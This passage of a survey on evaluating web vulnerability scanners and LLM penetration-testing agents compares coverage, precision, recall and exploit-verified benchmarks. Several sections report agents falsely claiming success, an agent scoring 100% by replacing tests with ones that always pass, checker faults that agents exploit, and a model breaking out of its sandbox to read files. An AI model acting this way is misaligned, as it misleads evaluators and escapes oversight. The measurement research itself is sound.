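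More recent scanners use LLMs to get further into an application. *YURASCANNER*, by Stafeev, Recktenwald and colleagues (2025), describes one that asks a model to list user tasks, such as adding a product, and then choose the clicks and forms for each. A conventional attack component from an older scanner, Black Widow, tests the forms for XSS. The researchers checked 1,818 valid tasks by hand and found that the scanner had completed 37% of them and reached the last step in another 25%. YuraScanner found 12 previously unknown XSS flaws, compared with three for Black Widow. Since both use the same attack component, the difference probably comes from how they explore the application.

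*Unlocking User-oriented Pages* (2025) reports that Hoyen, another LLM-guided scanner, doubled average page coverage in its developers' experiments. This result is not comparable with figures for code coverage, which are measured in lines of code rather than pages.

In the most detailed recent comparison, *SpiderSapien*, Olsson, Eriksson and colleagues (2026) ran their scanner of the same name and six others for eight hours on each of nine applications. SpiderSapien uses an LLM only to help with forms. It finds buttons through signs meant for human users, such as a mouse pointer that changes shape, and it works on whatever is visible at the time. On HotCRP, a program for managing conference papers, it was the only scanner to review a paper. YuraScanner drew up its task list at the start, before submitting a paper, so the list did not include reviewing one. SpiderSapien executed 36,429 lines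 of HotCRP's code, compared with 13,025 for YuraScanner.

Olsson and colleagues also checked every XSS report by hand and merged those with the same cause in the code. Their results for osCommerce, an online shop, show that coverage can be a weak predictor of findings. The line counts for the other scanners are sums of figures in the paper.

| Scanner | Lines of osCommerce code run | Confirmed XSS flaws |
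|---|---|---|
| SpiderSapien | 121,048 | 19 |
| EvoCrawl | 86,924 | 1 |
| YuraScanner | 84,268 | 24 |
| Black Ostrich | 81,701 | 0 |
| Arachni | 28,640 | 0 |
| ZAP | 10,060 | 0 |
| Wapiti | 7,848 | 0 |

EvoCrawl and YuraScanner ran about the same amount of code, but YuraScanner found 24 flaws and EvoCrawl found one. The three scanners with the lowest coverage found none. These results fit the idea that a scanner must reach code to find flaws in it, but that reaching it is not enough. Mistakes can also raise a scanner's line count. On TinyFileManager, a small file manager, ZAP ran slightly more code than SpiderSapien, partly because it submitted invalid forms, which triggered error-handling code.

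The manual checks mattered most for Arachni. Of the ten XSS flaws it reported in TinyFileManager, three were real, a precision of 30%. Arachni reuses the same test text, so once the application had stored that text, every input it tested afterwards looked vulnerable. Olsson and colleagues could not tell whether Arachni had detected the three real flaws or had just flagged everything. The other scanners use a different text for each test and raised no false alarms.

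These tests leave out login failures, a common reason scanners don't reach a flaw. Olsson and colleagues changed the applications so that every scanner was logged in automatically, because many could not log in reliably by themselves. Stafeev and colleagues also handled logins separately. This makes it easier to compare how scanners explore, but a scanner that cannot log in will do much worse for an ordinary user than these results suggest.

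### Counting against what all the tools found

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a large real application. Some evaluators therefore combine the real findings of all the tools they tested and treat this pooled ground truth as the full list. A tool's recall is then the share of that list it found.

In *A comprehensive benchmark of web application vulnerability scanners* (2024), the vendor Pentest-Tools.com compares its own scanner with five others on two deliberately vulnerable applications. Its staff checked each finding by hand, then divided the number of real flaws each scanner found by the number that all six found between them. Burp came first on one of the applications, DVWA, with 29 of 39 flaws (74%). If 39 is the combined total for the six scanners, as the vendor's formula implies, the calculation leaves out any flaw that all of them missed.

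Pooled recall cannot be lower than true recall, because the pool cannot contain more real flaws than the application does. WackoPicko shows how large the difference can be, because its designers know which flaws they put in it. In 2010, Acunetix found six of the sixteen flaws, a recall of 37.5%. The eleven scanners together found eight, so Acunetix's pooled recall would have been 75%. Only Burp found the command injection flaw, so without Burp the pool would have held seven flaws, and Acunetix's pooled recall would have been 86% for the same report.

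Adding more scanners may not improve the pool much, because scanners tend to have the same blind spots. The six that Khalil tested in 2018 would have added nothing to the pool from 2010. The fifteen flaws the students found suggest that a few human testers would have improved it far more. Pooling does preserve the ranking of the tools on a given target, since all their counts have the same denominator, but it doesn't show how much the top scanner missed.

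The vendor also calculates the false-positive rate as a share, dividing a scanner's false alarms by the total from all the scanners. This differs from both OWASP's false-positive rate and 1 minus precision. One very noisy scanner would lower every other scanner's rate. ZAP, with its attack strength set to the highest level, "Insane", wrongly reported 88 SQL injections on DVWA, and the vendor left ZAP out of the false-alarm chart for that application.

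A single run of a scanner can miss flaws that the same scanner finds in another run. SpiderSapien found 19 XSS flaws in osCommerce on its first run and 17 on its second, but only 12 were the same, for a total of 24. On Leantime, a project-management program, it found two flaws on the first run and nine on the second. In the first run, it had changed its username before it reached the form with the other seven, and the LLM then classified that form as too dangerous to submit.

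Surface coverage has the same problem when researchers measure it against a pool of the tools' findings. Stafeev and colleagues report that YuraScanner alone found 35.4% of the forms discovered by it and the comparison tools, but that total omits any form that none of them reached. For TinyFileManager, Olsson and colleagues instead read the code and listed 39 states that a scanner ought to reach, such as having renamed a file. Together, the seven scanners reached only 16 of them.

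None of the seven scanners reported an XSS flaw in DokuWiki, a program for running wikis. Olsson and colleagues examined DokuWiki by hand and found a fairly simple one in the settings form. SpiderSapien had reached the form but could not submit it, because the server rejects the whole form if any value is invalid, such as a folder that does not exist. A ground truth pooled from the scanners' reports would contain no XSS flaws for DokuWiki, so this flaw would not count as a miss for any of them.

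## What does a verified exploit prove, and how do benchmarks of LLM agents use it?

Olsson and colleagues had to check every XSS report by hand. A tool can do some of this checking itself by carrying out the attack and observing the effect, which is called exploit verification. A successful exploit proves that the target has a flaw, but doesn't show how many others it has. Benchmarks of LLM agents rely heavily on exploit verification to decide whether an agent has passed a task, though they differ in what counts as proof.

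### Scanners that confirm their own findings

Some commercial scanners follow up a suspected flaw with a harmless version of the attack. The vendor Invicti calls this "proof-based scanning". For example, if the scanner finds a possible SQL injection flaw, it can try to make the database reveal its version number and include that number in the report. The version number is much stronger evidence than an error message, and the reader doesn't have to reproduce the finding.

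A verified exploit proves that one finding is real, but it doesn't reveal flaws on pages that the crawler never reached or flaws that the scanner didn't flag. One tool in the first section reported 40 findings, 16 of them real, on an application with 20 known flaws. If it could confirm 10 of the 16, a report limited to confirmed findings would have a precision of 100%, up from 40%, but its recall would fall from 80% to 50%. The 30 unconfirmed findings would still include six real flaws, which a reader who treated "unconfirmed" as "false" would miss.

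A scanner cannot safely prove some flaws by exploiting them. To prove that an attacker can crash a site or delete its records, it would have to cause that damage. Other flaws, such as WackoPicko's reusable coupon, have effects that a program cannot recognise as wrong. Proving that encryption is weak by breaking it may take far longer than a scan.

### Four ways to check an agent's success

The simplest check comes from capture-the-flag contests, in which people break into practice targets to collect secret strings called flags. XBOW, which develops an LLM penetration tester, has published 104 web challenges of this kind, which it calls validation benchmarks. Each is a small application with a flaw and a hidden flag, and an agent passes if it obtains the flag.

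AutoPenBench also uses flags. According to *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), 22 of the benchmark's 33 tasks each isolate a basic security problem, and 11 use publicly known flaws in real software. Only seven of the 22 basic tasks involve web applications, while the other 15 cover access permissions, networks and cryptography. AutoPenBench also divides each task into milestones, so an evaluator can distinguish an agent that nearly succeeded from one that made no progress.

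A program can check a flag by comparing two strings, but the flag does not show how the agent got it. The agent may have guessed it, or the model may have memorised it from a solution published online. He et al. list CTFusion, a 2026 benchmark that detected 71 cases of memorisation. Removing those cases lowered success by 29%.

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) instead checks for damage to the application. It uses 40 critical flaws in free web applications, taken from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each known flaw in a particular product its own number. The entries were published between May and mid-June 2024. The agent receives the public description of the flaw in the "one-day" setting, but has to find a flaw itself in the "zero-day" setting.

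In both settings, the agent passes if it achieves any of eight outcomes:

- making the site unresponsive
- reading files on the server
- creating a file there
- reading a secret database table
- changing the database
- logging in as the administrator
- raising an ordinary user's privileges
- making the server contact a forbidden address

A grading program that runs alongside the application checks for these effects, for example by looking at when the administrator last logged in. Zhu and colleagues also wrote or reproduced a working exploit for every flaw, so they know that each task has a solution.

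The grader does not check which flaw the agent used. In one task, the catalogued flaw was an SQL injection in a payroll program's page for pay items. The agent AutoGPT instead found an SQL injection in the login form and got in as the administrator, which counted as a success. A client would want to know about the login flaw, but finding it does not show that the agent could find the catalogued one. Zhu and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent gets no credit for a kind of harm the grader does not check for.

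In *Shell or Nothing*, Mai, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that finding a flag is a poor substitute for the goal of a real penetration test. In their benchmark, TermiBench, the agent is given only a range of network addresses and must obtain a remote shell, which is a command line on the target machine. Each of the 510 hosts runs one vulnerable service, and 480 of them also run one, three, five or seven harmless services. These resemble the OWASP Benchmark's decoys, but an agent that wrongly suspects one wastes time without losing points.

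TermiBench's 510 hosts contain only 30 different flaws, an average of 17 hosts per flaw, so they provide less evidence than 510 unrelated targets would. A shell is strong evidence that an attacker could do serious damage, but requiring one meant that Mai and colleagues had to limit the benchmark to flaws that let an attacker run commands on the machine. An XSS flaw, or one that exposes another customer's invoice, would not normally qualify.

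CyberGym has 1,507 tasks based on known flaws in open-source software, mostly not web applications. The agent has to produce an input that triggers the flaw, usually by crashing the program. It passes only if the input works on the vulnerable version but not on the version in which the developers fixed the flaw. A crash from an unrelated flaw would normally occur in both versions, so this check ties success to one particular flaw. However, the check requires a fixed version, and a crash alone does not show that an attacker could take control.

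| Benchmark | Tasks | Proof of success | Would a different flaw count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| XBOW's challenges | 104 | Hidden flag | Yes, if it led to the flag |
| AutoPenBench | 33 | Hidden flag | Yes, if it led to the flag |
| CVE-Bench | 40 | Any of eight outcomes | Yes, if it produced one of them |
| TermiBench | 510 | Remote shell | Yes, if it gave a shell |
| CyberGym | 1,507 | Input works on the vulnerable version and not on the fixed one | Normally not |

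An evaluator can also combine checks. ExploitGym, a benchmark of known flaws in browsers, operating systems and other software, generates a new flag for each target. Agents sometimes reach the flag through a different flaw, so as a second check an LLM judges whether the agent exploited the intended one. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had each tested model judge its own runs. The benchmark's developers had validated this kind of judge against expert-audited runs, but a model's judgement of its own work is weaker evidence than a flag.

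### Why evaluators ask for proof

Once a task exists, checking an exploit costs little. Zhu and colleagues needed 5 to 24 hours of human work to set up each flaw and its exploit, but could then run an agent on it for $0.60 to $1.70. The check is also easy to repeat, because a program applies the same rule every time, whereas two people may disagree about whether a written finding is convincing. Fan and colleagues contrast exploit checks with programming tasks, where even a large suite of tests cannot guarantee that the code is correct.

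The best argument for verifying exploits is that agents often claim to have succeeded when they have not. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three systems 20 tasks, each with a publicly known flaw. They told each system the flaw's CVE number and what evidence to bring back, such as the contents of a certain file. They ran each system on two models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, with three attempts per task on each model, for a total of 360 runs.

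The systems claimed success in 132 runs. The researchers read the complete record of every run and accepted 69 of those claims. If each claim counts as a finding, the systems' precision was 52%.

Some of the rejected claims lacked proper evidence. In one run, PentestGPT tried to run a command on the target, received a server error instead of the command's output, and continued as though the attack had worked. In other cases, a system had guessed the answer or obtained it without using the designated flaw.

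Yu and colleagues found mistaken judgements about success in about half of the 291 failed runs. With GPT-5.1, the share was 7% for PentestGPT, which relies on a person to run its commands, and 90% for EnIGMA, an autonomous system designed for capture-the-flag contests. How often a system mistakes failure for success evidently depends on more than the model.

GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 are well behind the current models, so newer agents may make fewer false claims. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to falsely claim to have completed a task. But an evaluator cannot know how many claims are false without checking them.

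The study's standard was stricter than that of most automatic checkers. The researchers would reject a lucky guess that a flag check could accept, and they would also have rejected AutoGPT's break-in through the payroll program's login form. Their standard makes sense for measuring whether an agent can exploit a named flaw, but is too strict for measuring whether the agent found something a client should fix.

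Requiring proof can also exclude real flaws. In about 8% of the failed runs, the system got partway through a working exploit but did not produce the required evidence. In one of these, PentestAgent ran a command on the target and saved the result there, but could not reliably retrieve it. The run counted as a failure, although a client could have learned from a description of it that the flaw was real.

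### Faults in the checkers

A checker can itself produce false positives by accepting an attack that never worked. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on CVE-Bench, looked for such faults in agent benchmarks. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, they reported flaws in how seven of ten other popular benchmarks judged success, and two faults in CVE-Bench.

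One fault was in the check for a type of SQL injection in which the attacker makes the database pause and infers information from the delay. The checker looked for the pause instruction in the database's log, but the database can log an instruction without running it, so an agent could pass without a working attack. According to Zhu and colleagues, this inflated agents' performance by 32.5 percentage points, equivalent to 13 of the 40 tasks.

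The other fault affected the task of making the server contact a forbidden address. The checker recorded that a request had arrived but not where it came from, so an agent on the same network could pass by sending the request itself. The researchers became suspicious when agents kept passing this test. After they blocked direct requests, success rates fell by 10%.

Version 2.0 of CVE-Bench corrected both faults, but Fan and colleagues found another while using version 2.1. In WordPress tasks, the checker compares the site's state before and after the attack and treats a difference as success. It could take the first snapshot before WordPress had finished setting up its database, so an agent that did nothing might have passed because of changes WordPress itself made.

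Testing an agent that does nothing is an easy way to find faults like this. OWASP similarly uses imaginary useless scanners to explain its score. When Zhu and colleagues ran a do-nothing agent on a customer-service benchmark, it passed 38% of the airline tasks. Some of the requests were impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and for these the checker accepted any run that left the bookings unchanged.

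Faults in a benchmark's tasks can also make capable agents fail. Fan and colleagues left out eight of the 200 tasks in another benchmark, NYU CTF Bench, because seven would not start reliably and one lacked a file it needed. In another task, old processes could pile up until the target ran out of memory.

As agents improve, evaluators also have to protect the grader from the agent. CVE-Bench forbids attacks on its grader, but the rule alone does not prevent them. Zhu and colleagues showed that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, without solving any task, by replacing the tests with ones that always passed. Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed test environment, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity, but an agent that can do this might also be able to find a flag without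 attacking the target.

### Scores in 2026

Scores have risen so fast that some of these benchmarks no longer separate the best models. He and colleagues report that the best result in the 2025 paper that introduced CyberGym was 17.9%, on one of the benchmark's four difficulty levels. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% and Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*. By September, Anthropic had dropped CyberGym from its system card because it was saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to be informative. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports the same problem with many of the tests first used to compare GPT-5.5 with an earlier Mythos model, and says it added to confusion about which model was better.

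Scores on CVE-Bench are harder to interpret. According to the original paper's abstract, the best agent exploited up to 13% of the flaws, but the results section gives 13% for the zero-day setting and 25% for the one-day setting. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% in the zero-day setting on 34 of the 40 tasks. According to Fan and colleagues, that test used version 1.0, from before the checker was corrected, so the score may include some attacks that did not work.

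Fan and colleagues tested four models with their own agent, CyberEvolver, on version 2.1. The best model, Kimi-K2.5, solved 37.5% of tasks in the zero-day setting and 45% in the one-day setting. These figures are far below 90%, but the two tests used different models, scaffolds, versions and task sets, so nobody can tell how much each difference contributed to the gap.

The number of attempts matters too. CyberEvolver could try each task up to 16 times, revising its scaffold after each round of failures. The researchers also ran the unrevised starting version 16 times on each task. All figures below are for Kimi-K2.5.

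| Benchmark | Starting agent, one attempt | Starting agent, best of 16 | CyberEvolver, up to 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPenBench | 52.5% | 60.6% | 72.7% |
| CVE-Bench 2.1, zero-day | 18.3% | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| CVE-Bench 2.1, one-day | 26.1% | 37.5% | 45.0% |

For comparison, Mai and colleagues' agent solved 15 of AutoPenBench's 33 tasks (45%) in 2025, with up to five attempts at each.

CyberEvolver also stops as soon as the checker confirms a success. A client's application has no flag or grading program, so an agent testing it would have to judge which of its attempts had worked. The three systems that Yu and colleagues tested were bad at judging this, so a score based on the best of many checked attempts may overstate how useful an agent would be without a checker.

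Laboratories have moved on to harder tests, in which the agent usually has to turn a flaw into full control of a program. In June, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, less than half its CyberGym score. Anthropic also uses two tests of its own. In one, a model must find flaws in open-source programs and exploit them as far as it can. It gets a low score for causing a crash and the top score for taking control of what the program does next. In the other, the model starts from known crashes in the Firefox browser and must produce a working exploit.

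| Model (safeguards off for Mythos 5.1) | Open-source test: runs that found a flaw | Open-source test: top scores | Firefox test: working exploits in 250 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 78.7% | 17 | 245 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 80.0% | 13 | 221 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.4% | 4 | 131 |

None of the four cybersecurity capability tests in Anthropic's card covers web applications, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well these models would test a website. They do show that finding flaws and exploiting them are different skills. The three models found flaws in the open-source programs about equally often, but Mythos 5.1 got the top score about four times as often as Opus 5. A benchmark that counted only complete exploits would rank Opus 5 far below Mythos 5.1, even though Opus 5 would have given the programs' owners almost as many flaws to fix.

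## What does an exploit-verified success rate leave out?

Precision and recall are calculated from an agent's findings, but an exploit-verified success rate is the share of tasks it completes, so false alarms don't lower the rate and finding other real flaws in the same target doesn't raise it. Many tasks also include a description of what to look for, and few involve flaws that are hard for a program to check. A high success rate shows that an agent can break into applications, but it is weak evidence of how good a report the agent would write for a client.

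### Three agents with the same success rate

Suppose a benchmark has ten target applications with 100 known vulnerabilities between them. In each target, the checker accepts only one particular exploit. Three agents each pass eight of the ten tasks and also report every vulnerability they think they have found.

| Agent | Success rate | Findings | Real | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
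| A | 80% | 8 | 8 | 100% | 8% | 0.15 |
| B | 80% | 60 | 45 | 75% | 45% | 0.56 |
| C | 80% | 160 | 8 | 5% | 8% | 0.06 |

Agent A reports only the eight flaws it exploited. All eight are real, but a client who fixed them would still have 92 known flaws. Agent B reports 37 real flaws beyond the eight that earned it points, along with 15 false alarms. Agent C reports eight real flaws and 152 false alarms. If checking each finding took half an hour, the client would need 4 hours for A's report, 30 for B's and 80 for C's. That would be 40 minutes per real flaw with B and 10 hours with C.

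A success rate of 80% puts almost no limits on recall or precision. If an agent reports the flaws it exploits, eight passes mean that it found at least eight of the 100 flaws, so its recall is at least 8%. Recall could be as high as 100%, since an agent can find a flaw that it fails to exploit. Precision could be anything above zero. An agent could also report all 90 of the flaws that the checker doesn't test, with no false alarms, and have a success rate of 0%.

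The example depends on the targets having ten flaws each on average. If each target had only one flaw, eight passes would mean a recall of at least 80%. The success rate would then be a fair substitute for recall, but it still would not reveal false alarms.

The systems that Yu and colleagues tested made 63 false claims, but their success rate of 19% would have been the same if they had made none. A solve rate also cannot reveal an agent's habit of inventing a tool's output, as He and colleagues point out.

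### One flag and 20 flaws

Xben-090 is one of 104 challenges that XBOW published, and an agent normally passes it by obtaining a single flag. Conde and colleagues instead treated it as an application that a client wanted tested. Security researchers started with the vulnerabilities disclosed with the challenge, then added others as they analysed the application and ran agents on it. They listed 20 vulnerabilities in total, using roughly the standard of a human penetration tester's report.

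An agent that got the flag through one of these 20 flaws and then stopped would have a recall of 5%, but under the usual scoring it would do as well as an agent that found all 20. Agents also raised many false alarms on this challenge. Even those that reported few findings tended to get a large share of them wrong, which a flag check would not have revealed either.

This is only one challenge, and the other 103 may have far fewer flaws. But it shows that a target built around one flag can contain many other flaws, including some its designers did not intend. Evaluators therefore cannot assume that success rate approximates recall just because each target has one official flaw.

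When a target has several flaws, an agent may also keep choosing the easiest. In *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, Happe and Cito (2025) report that in earlier research by Happe and others, models tested on a Linux practice machine with several weaknesses always took the same simple routes. The researchers therefore built a separate machine for each class of weakness. Tests on these machines show which classes a model can exploit, but the model no longer has to search a larger system or decide which lead to follow.

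The eight passes in the imaginary example could have the same problem. If all eight were SQL injections, each agent's success rate would still be 80%, but nobody could tell from it whether the agent could exploit any other type of vulnerability.

### Being told what to look for

In the best-known example of how much a hint can matter, Fang, Bindu and colleagues tested agents on 15 known flaws in websites, Python packages and container management software (*LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, 2024). An agent using GPT-4 exploited 13 of them (87%) when given the CVE description, but only one (7%) without it. Agents using nine other models exploited none.

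The 87% is the share of flaws that the agent exploited in at least one of five attempts. Only 40% of its individual attempts succeeded, but failed attempts did not lower the score as long as one worked. Without the description, GPT-4 identified the correct flaw in five of the 15 cases but could exploit only one, which gives the 7%. The other four counted as failures, although a client would have wanted to hear about them.

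Fang and colleagues also scored two conventional tools, ZAP and the exploit toolkit Metasploit, at 0%. This is a poor comparison between scanners and agents. The researchers could not run the tools on several targets, such as the Python packages, and they acknowledge that neither tool can exploit flaws autonomously. Happe and Cito also warn that ZAP's "baseline" mode stops after one minute by default, which is too short for a proper test.

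*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, measured the effect of hints using 40 flaws in 25 open-source systems. Organisations had paid "bug bounties", rewards of $10 to $30,485, to the people who reported these flaws. In the Exploit task, the agent receives details of one flaw and a program that checks for a particular effect. In the Detect task, it must find a flaw without a description. In both tasks, the agent receives the system's source code and any logins it needs, and must produce a working exploit. The agents had up to three attempts at each task.

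| Agent | Detect | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' own agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% (2 of 40) | 67.5% (27 of 40) |
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% (2 of 40) | 57.5% (23 of 40) |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 5% (2 of 40) | 32.5% (13 of 40) |
| Codex CLI, o3-high | 12.5% (5 of 40) | 47.5% (19 of 40) |

The researchers' own agent exploited 27 flaws when it knew about them (the Exploit task) but only two when it had to find them (the Detect task). Exploit scores did not predict Detect scores. Three agents tied on Detect although one exploited twice as many known flaws as another, and the agent with the best Detect score came third on Exploit. The difference between two successes and five is too small to rank the agents reliably, but the gap between the two tasks is large for every agent.

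Agents with the same Detect score found different flaws. In the first version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues report that the three agents that scored 5% found flaws worth $1,025, $1,350 and $2,400 in rewards, so the agents cannot all have found the same two flaws.

Agents were also tested with two intermediate levels of help. At one, the agent learned only the flaw's CWE type, and at the other it also saw the title of the bounty report. Agents did better with more information. To interpret a success rate, a reader therefore needs to know which hint the agent had.

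Detect still does not measure recall. An agent would fail if it described a flaw correctly but could not exploit it. It would also fail if it exploited a real flaw outside the researchers' list, unless the attack caused damage that the checker could recognise. The agent makes one submission per attempt, so it gets no credit for a long and accurate report.

Later results vary. Zhu and colleagues found that agents generally did better on CVE-Bench with a description of the vulnerability than without one, except for AutoGPT, which could look for easier flaws when it had no description. In Fan and colleagues' 2026 tests on the same benchmark, the description raised the best agent's score by only 7.5 percentage points, compared with 80 points in the 2024 study.

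Other recent tests compare finding a flaw with later stages of the work:

- CyberGym-E2E has 920 tasks in which an agent must find a flaw in open-source software, demonstrate it and write a fix. According to He and colleagues, the success rate was 7.6% for the whole process and 82.3% for writing the fix alone. They regard finding the flaw as the main obstacle, although an agent can also fail at the later stages.
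- PentestEval splits a penetration test into stages. He and colleagues report an average score of 0.41 on the separate stages, but fully autonomous agents completed fewer than 6% of whole tests.
- OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, reports results for five newer agents on 51 flaws in source code. Their success at finding flaws ranged from 45% to 92%. Once they had found a flaw, they fixed it in 70% to 94% of cases.

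The best agent in the OpenSSF tests was good at finding flaws, so the 5% in BountyBench should not be taken as typical of agents today. But the agents differed more in finding flaws than in fixing them, so a benchmark that gave them the flaw would have missed much of the difference between them. None of the three tests is mainly about websites, so they are only indirect evidence for web penetration testing.

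Even without a description, a task usually implies that the target has a flaw. He et al. note that in a typical capture-the-flag challenge, the organisers have already identified the target, the flaw is known to exist, and nobody is defending the system. In a real application, many pages have no flaws, and a good tester should report none there. A benchmark in which every target is vulnerable cannot test this, but the OWASP Benchmark does so by including decoys.

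### Flaws without an automatic check

A benchmark can score only the flaws for which someone has built a check, as with TermiBench and its remote shells.

Broken access control is particularly hard to check. One of the flaws included in BountyBench let a user of Lunary, a platform for AI developers, delete someone else's project. The site would keep running normally afterward, and a deleted project looks the same whether its owner or an intruder deleted it. Zhang and colleagues solved the problem as CyberGym does, by also running the agent's exploit on a copy with the flaw fixed, where it should fail to delete the project.

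This method can cover many types of flaw, including nine of the ten risks in the OWASP Top 10. But the researchers had to set up each system, reproduce each flaw, and write or verify a fix, which took a lot of manual work. The method also needs a known flaw, so it cannot confirm an access-control problem that the agent discovers first. Some benchmarks leave out access control because checking it is expensive, but a benchmark with enough money and staff could include it.

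Other practical constraints affect which flaws become tasks. Fang and colleagues left out flaws in closed-source software and flaws they could not reproduce. Their 15 flaws are therefore a sample of those that researchers could rebuild in a laboratory, and an agent's success on them may not carry over to flaws they could not rebuild.

A benchmark can also include work that a client has not asked for. Happe and Cito counted only 19 web penetration-testing tasks among the 200 in NYU CTF Bench. Most of the others belong to fields such as cryptography and forensics, so an agent's overall score could rise a great deal without any improvement on websites. Happe and Cito also found that benchmark developers usually state each task's attack class, but not how much of the field their tasks cover.

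Cobalt, which sells human and automated penetration tests, reports in *We Scored 99% on AI Pentesting Benchmarks* that its agents got worse at testing real applications as their benchmark scores rose. The agents solved 103 of XBOW's 104 challenges after the company changed their prompts, specialisations and "win conditions" (what they treat as success). It also tuned them to well-known practice applications. Cobalt decided not to sell that version.

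This is plausible, because an agent whose goal is to find a flag may stop looking once it has one. But Cobalt gives no figures for the decline and does not explain how it was measured. The company also has a commercial reason to argue that benchmarks matter less than its own experience. Its account illustrates a risk, but outsiders cannot tell how large the effect was.

Some of Cobalt's criticisms of the challenges also go too far. Cobalt says the challenges never test access control between user roles, the second most common type of flaw in its own web tests. But it also says each challenge belongs to a class in the OWASP Top 10, where broken access control ranks first. It describes each challenge as having one artificial flaw, but Conde and colleagues listed 20 vulnerabilities in xben-090.

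To show that its tests are thorough, Cobalt says that a standard run of its product covers more than 100 endpoints (addresses where the application accepts requests) and sends more than 10,000 requests. These figures measure surface coverage and effort, but not how many flaws the product missed or how many of its findings were false.

### How often researchers use other measures

Success rates dominate the testing of offensive agents. Happe and Cito reviewed 19 papers describing 18 prototypes, and every paper reported whether the agent had completed each task. Papers on six of the prototypes also measured progress through intermediate steps. Seven papers counted invalid commands, which are a different kind of error from false findings.

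Happe and Cito's table of measures has no column for precision or recall, but researchers may still have measured something similar. One of the 19 papers presents PenHeal, an agent that also suggests fixes, and Nie and colleagues report that it improved "vulnerability coverage" by 31%.

Of the benchmarks in He and colleagues' survey, 11 mainly use pass or fail, four give partial credit, two compare agents with human teams and two take task difficulty into account. Partial credit usually measures progress towards one chosen goal, so an agent still gets nothing for finding unrelated flaws and loses nothing for false alarms.

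The success rate can also penalise an agent for using an unexpected method. Happe and Cito give the example of a benchmark that expects a command from a certain tool. If a newer model uses that tool's successor, the checker may not count the step as complete. They recommend defining steps by their results instead.

Precision and recall are more common in the wider research on LLM security agents. Nie and colleagues recorded which measures of effectiveness appeared in the 100 papers they reviewed, many of which used more than one.

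| Measure | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Success or completion | 51% |
| Precision, recall or F1 | 34% |
| Time | 25% |
| Accuracy | 23% |
| Error rates, such as false positives | 12% |
| Coverage, such as code or categories of challenge | 10% |
| Number of confirmed findings | 7% |

These papers cover much more than penetration testing, including malware analysis and intrusion detection. They mostly use precision and recall when an agent has to detect or classify something, and success rates when a task has a clear end, such as obtaining a flag. Penetration testing could be either kind of task, because a tester both looks for flaws and exploits them, but evaluators of LLM testers have mostly treated it as a task with a clear end.

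Nie and colleagues also found that only 11% of the papers measured hallucination, which includes unsupported claims and made-up evidence. They point out that a final success or failure score does not show whether the agent made up evidence along the way.

### When a success rate is the right measure

Someone assessing the risk from a new model may only need to know whether it can cause harm at all. An attacker needs only one way into a system, so the flaws that the agent missed don't matter to them. The three imaginary agents can all break into eight of ten targets, so for this purpose they may deserve the same score. Zhang and colleagues note that the British and American government AI institutes used Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag challenges, to test models before release. Anthropic also used it in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

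False alarms also matter less to an attacker, because a failed attempt may use only some time and computing power. But on a defended system, it could alert the owner. Happe and Cito found that none of the benchmarks they reviewed had active defenders, so a success rate from these tests may overstate what an agent could do against a company watching for attacks. PACEbench, a later benchmark, included tasks in which agents had to get past a web application firewall, which blocks suspicious requests. Every agent tested on PACEbench scored zero on those tasks, according to He and colleagues.

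Giving the agent a description of the flaw can also be realistic in a risk assessment. Fang and colleagues studied the period after a flaw becomes public but before every owner has installed the fix. Attackers can read the description during that time, so the 87% is more relevant to this danger. The 7% is more relevant to a client who wants to find unknown flaws.

A low score is weak evidence that a model is safe, because the agent may only have needed a better scaffold or more attempts. Fan and colleagues roughly doubled one model's success rate on CVE-Bench by letting the agent revise its scaffold between attempts. A success is much stronger evidence, since it proves that the agent can carry out the attack, at least under the test's conditions.

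Success rates are also hard to inflate by reporting more. Agent C's 152 false alarms did not raise its score, whereas a tool can raise its recall by reporting everything that looks suspicious. For this reason, a reader who could have only one number might reasonably prefer a success rate to recall.

When agents differ greatly in ability, those that are better at exploiting flaws may also be better at finding them. This seems less likely to hold for agents of similar strength. The three Claude models, for example, were about equally good at finding flaws but not at exploiting them. The ties on BountyBench's Detect task also suggest this, but they are weak evidence because each agent had only two successes.

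The strongest practical argument for a success rate is that the evaluator has to know of only one exploitable flaw in each target. Calculating recall requires a list of all such flaws, which Conde and colleagues acknowledge is often impossible to get for a realistic target. An incomplete list can also make precision look too low, because a real flaw missing from the list counts as a false alarm until an expert checks it.

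PenHeal's developers tested it on a practice machine called Metasploitable 2 and listed the types of attack they believed the machine allowed. Happe and Cito point out that public guides to the machine describe others, which makes the coverage figures invalid. They had the same difficulty with GOAD, a practice network of five Windows servers and 30 user accounts on which Happe and others had tested agents. GOAD has dozens of possible attack routes and no authoritative list of them. The researchers could count the computers and accounts an agent had taken over, but not estimate what share of the network's vulnerabilities it had found.

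## Which parts of scanner scoring fail for agents?

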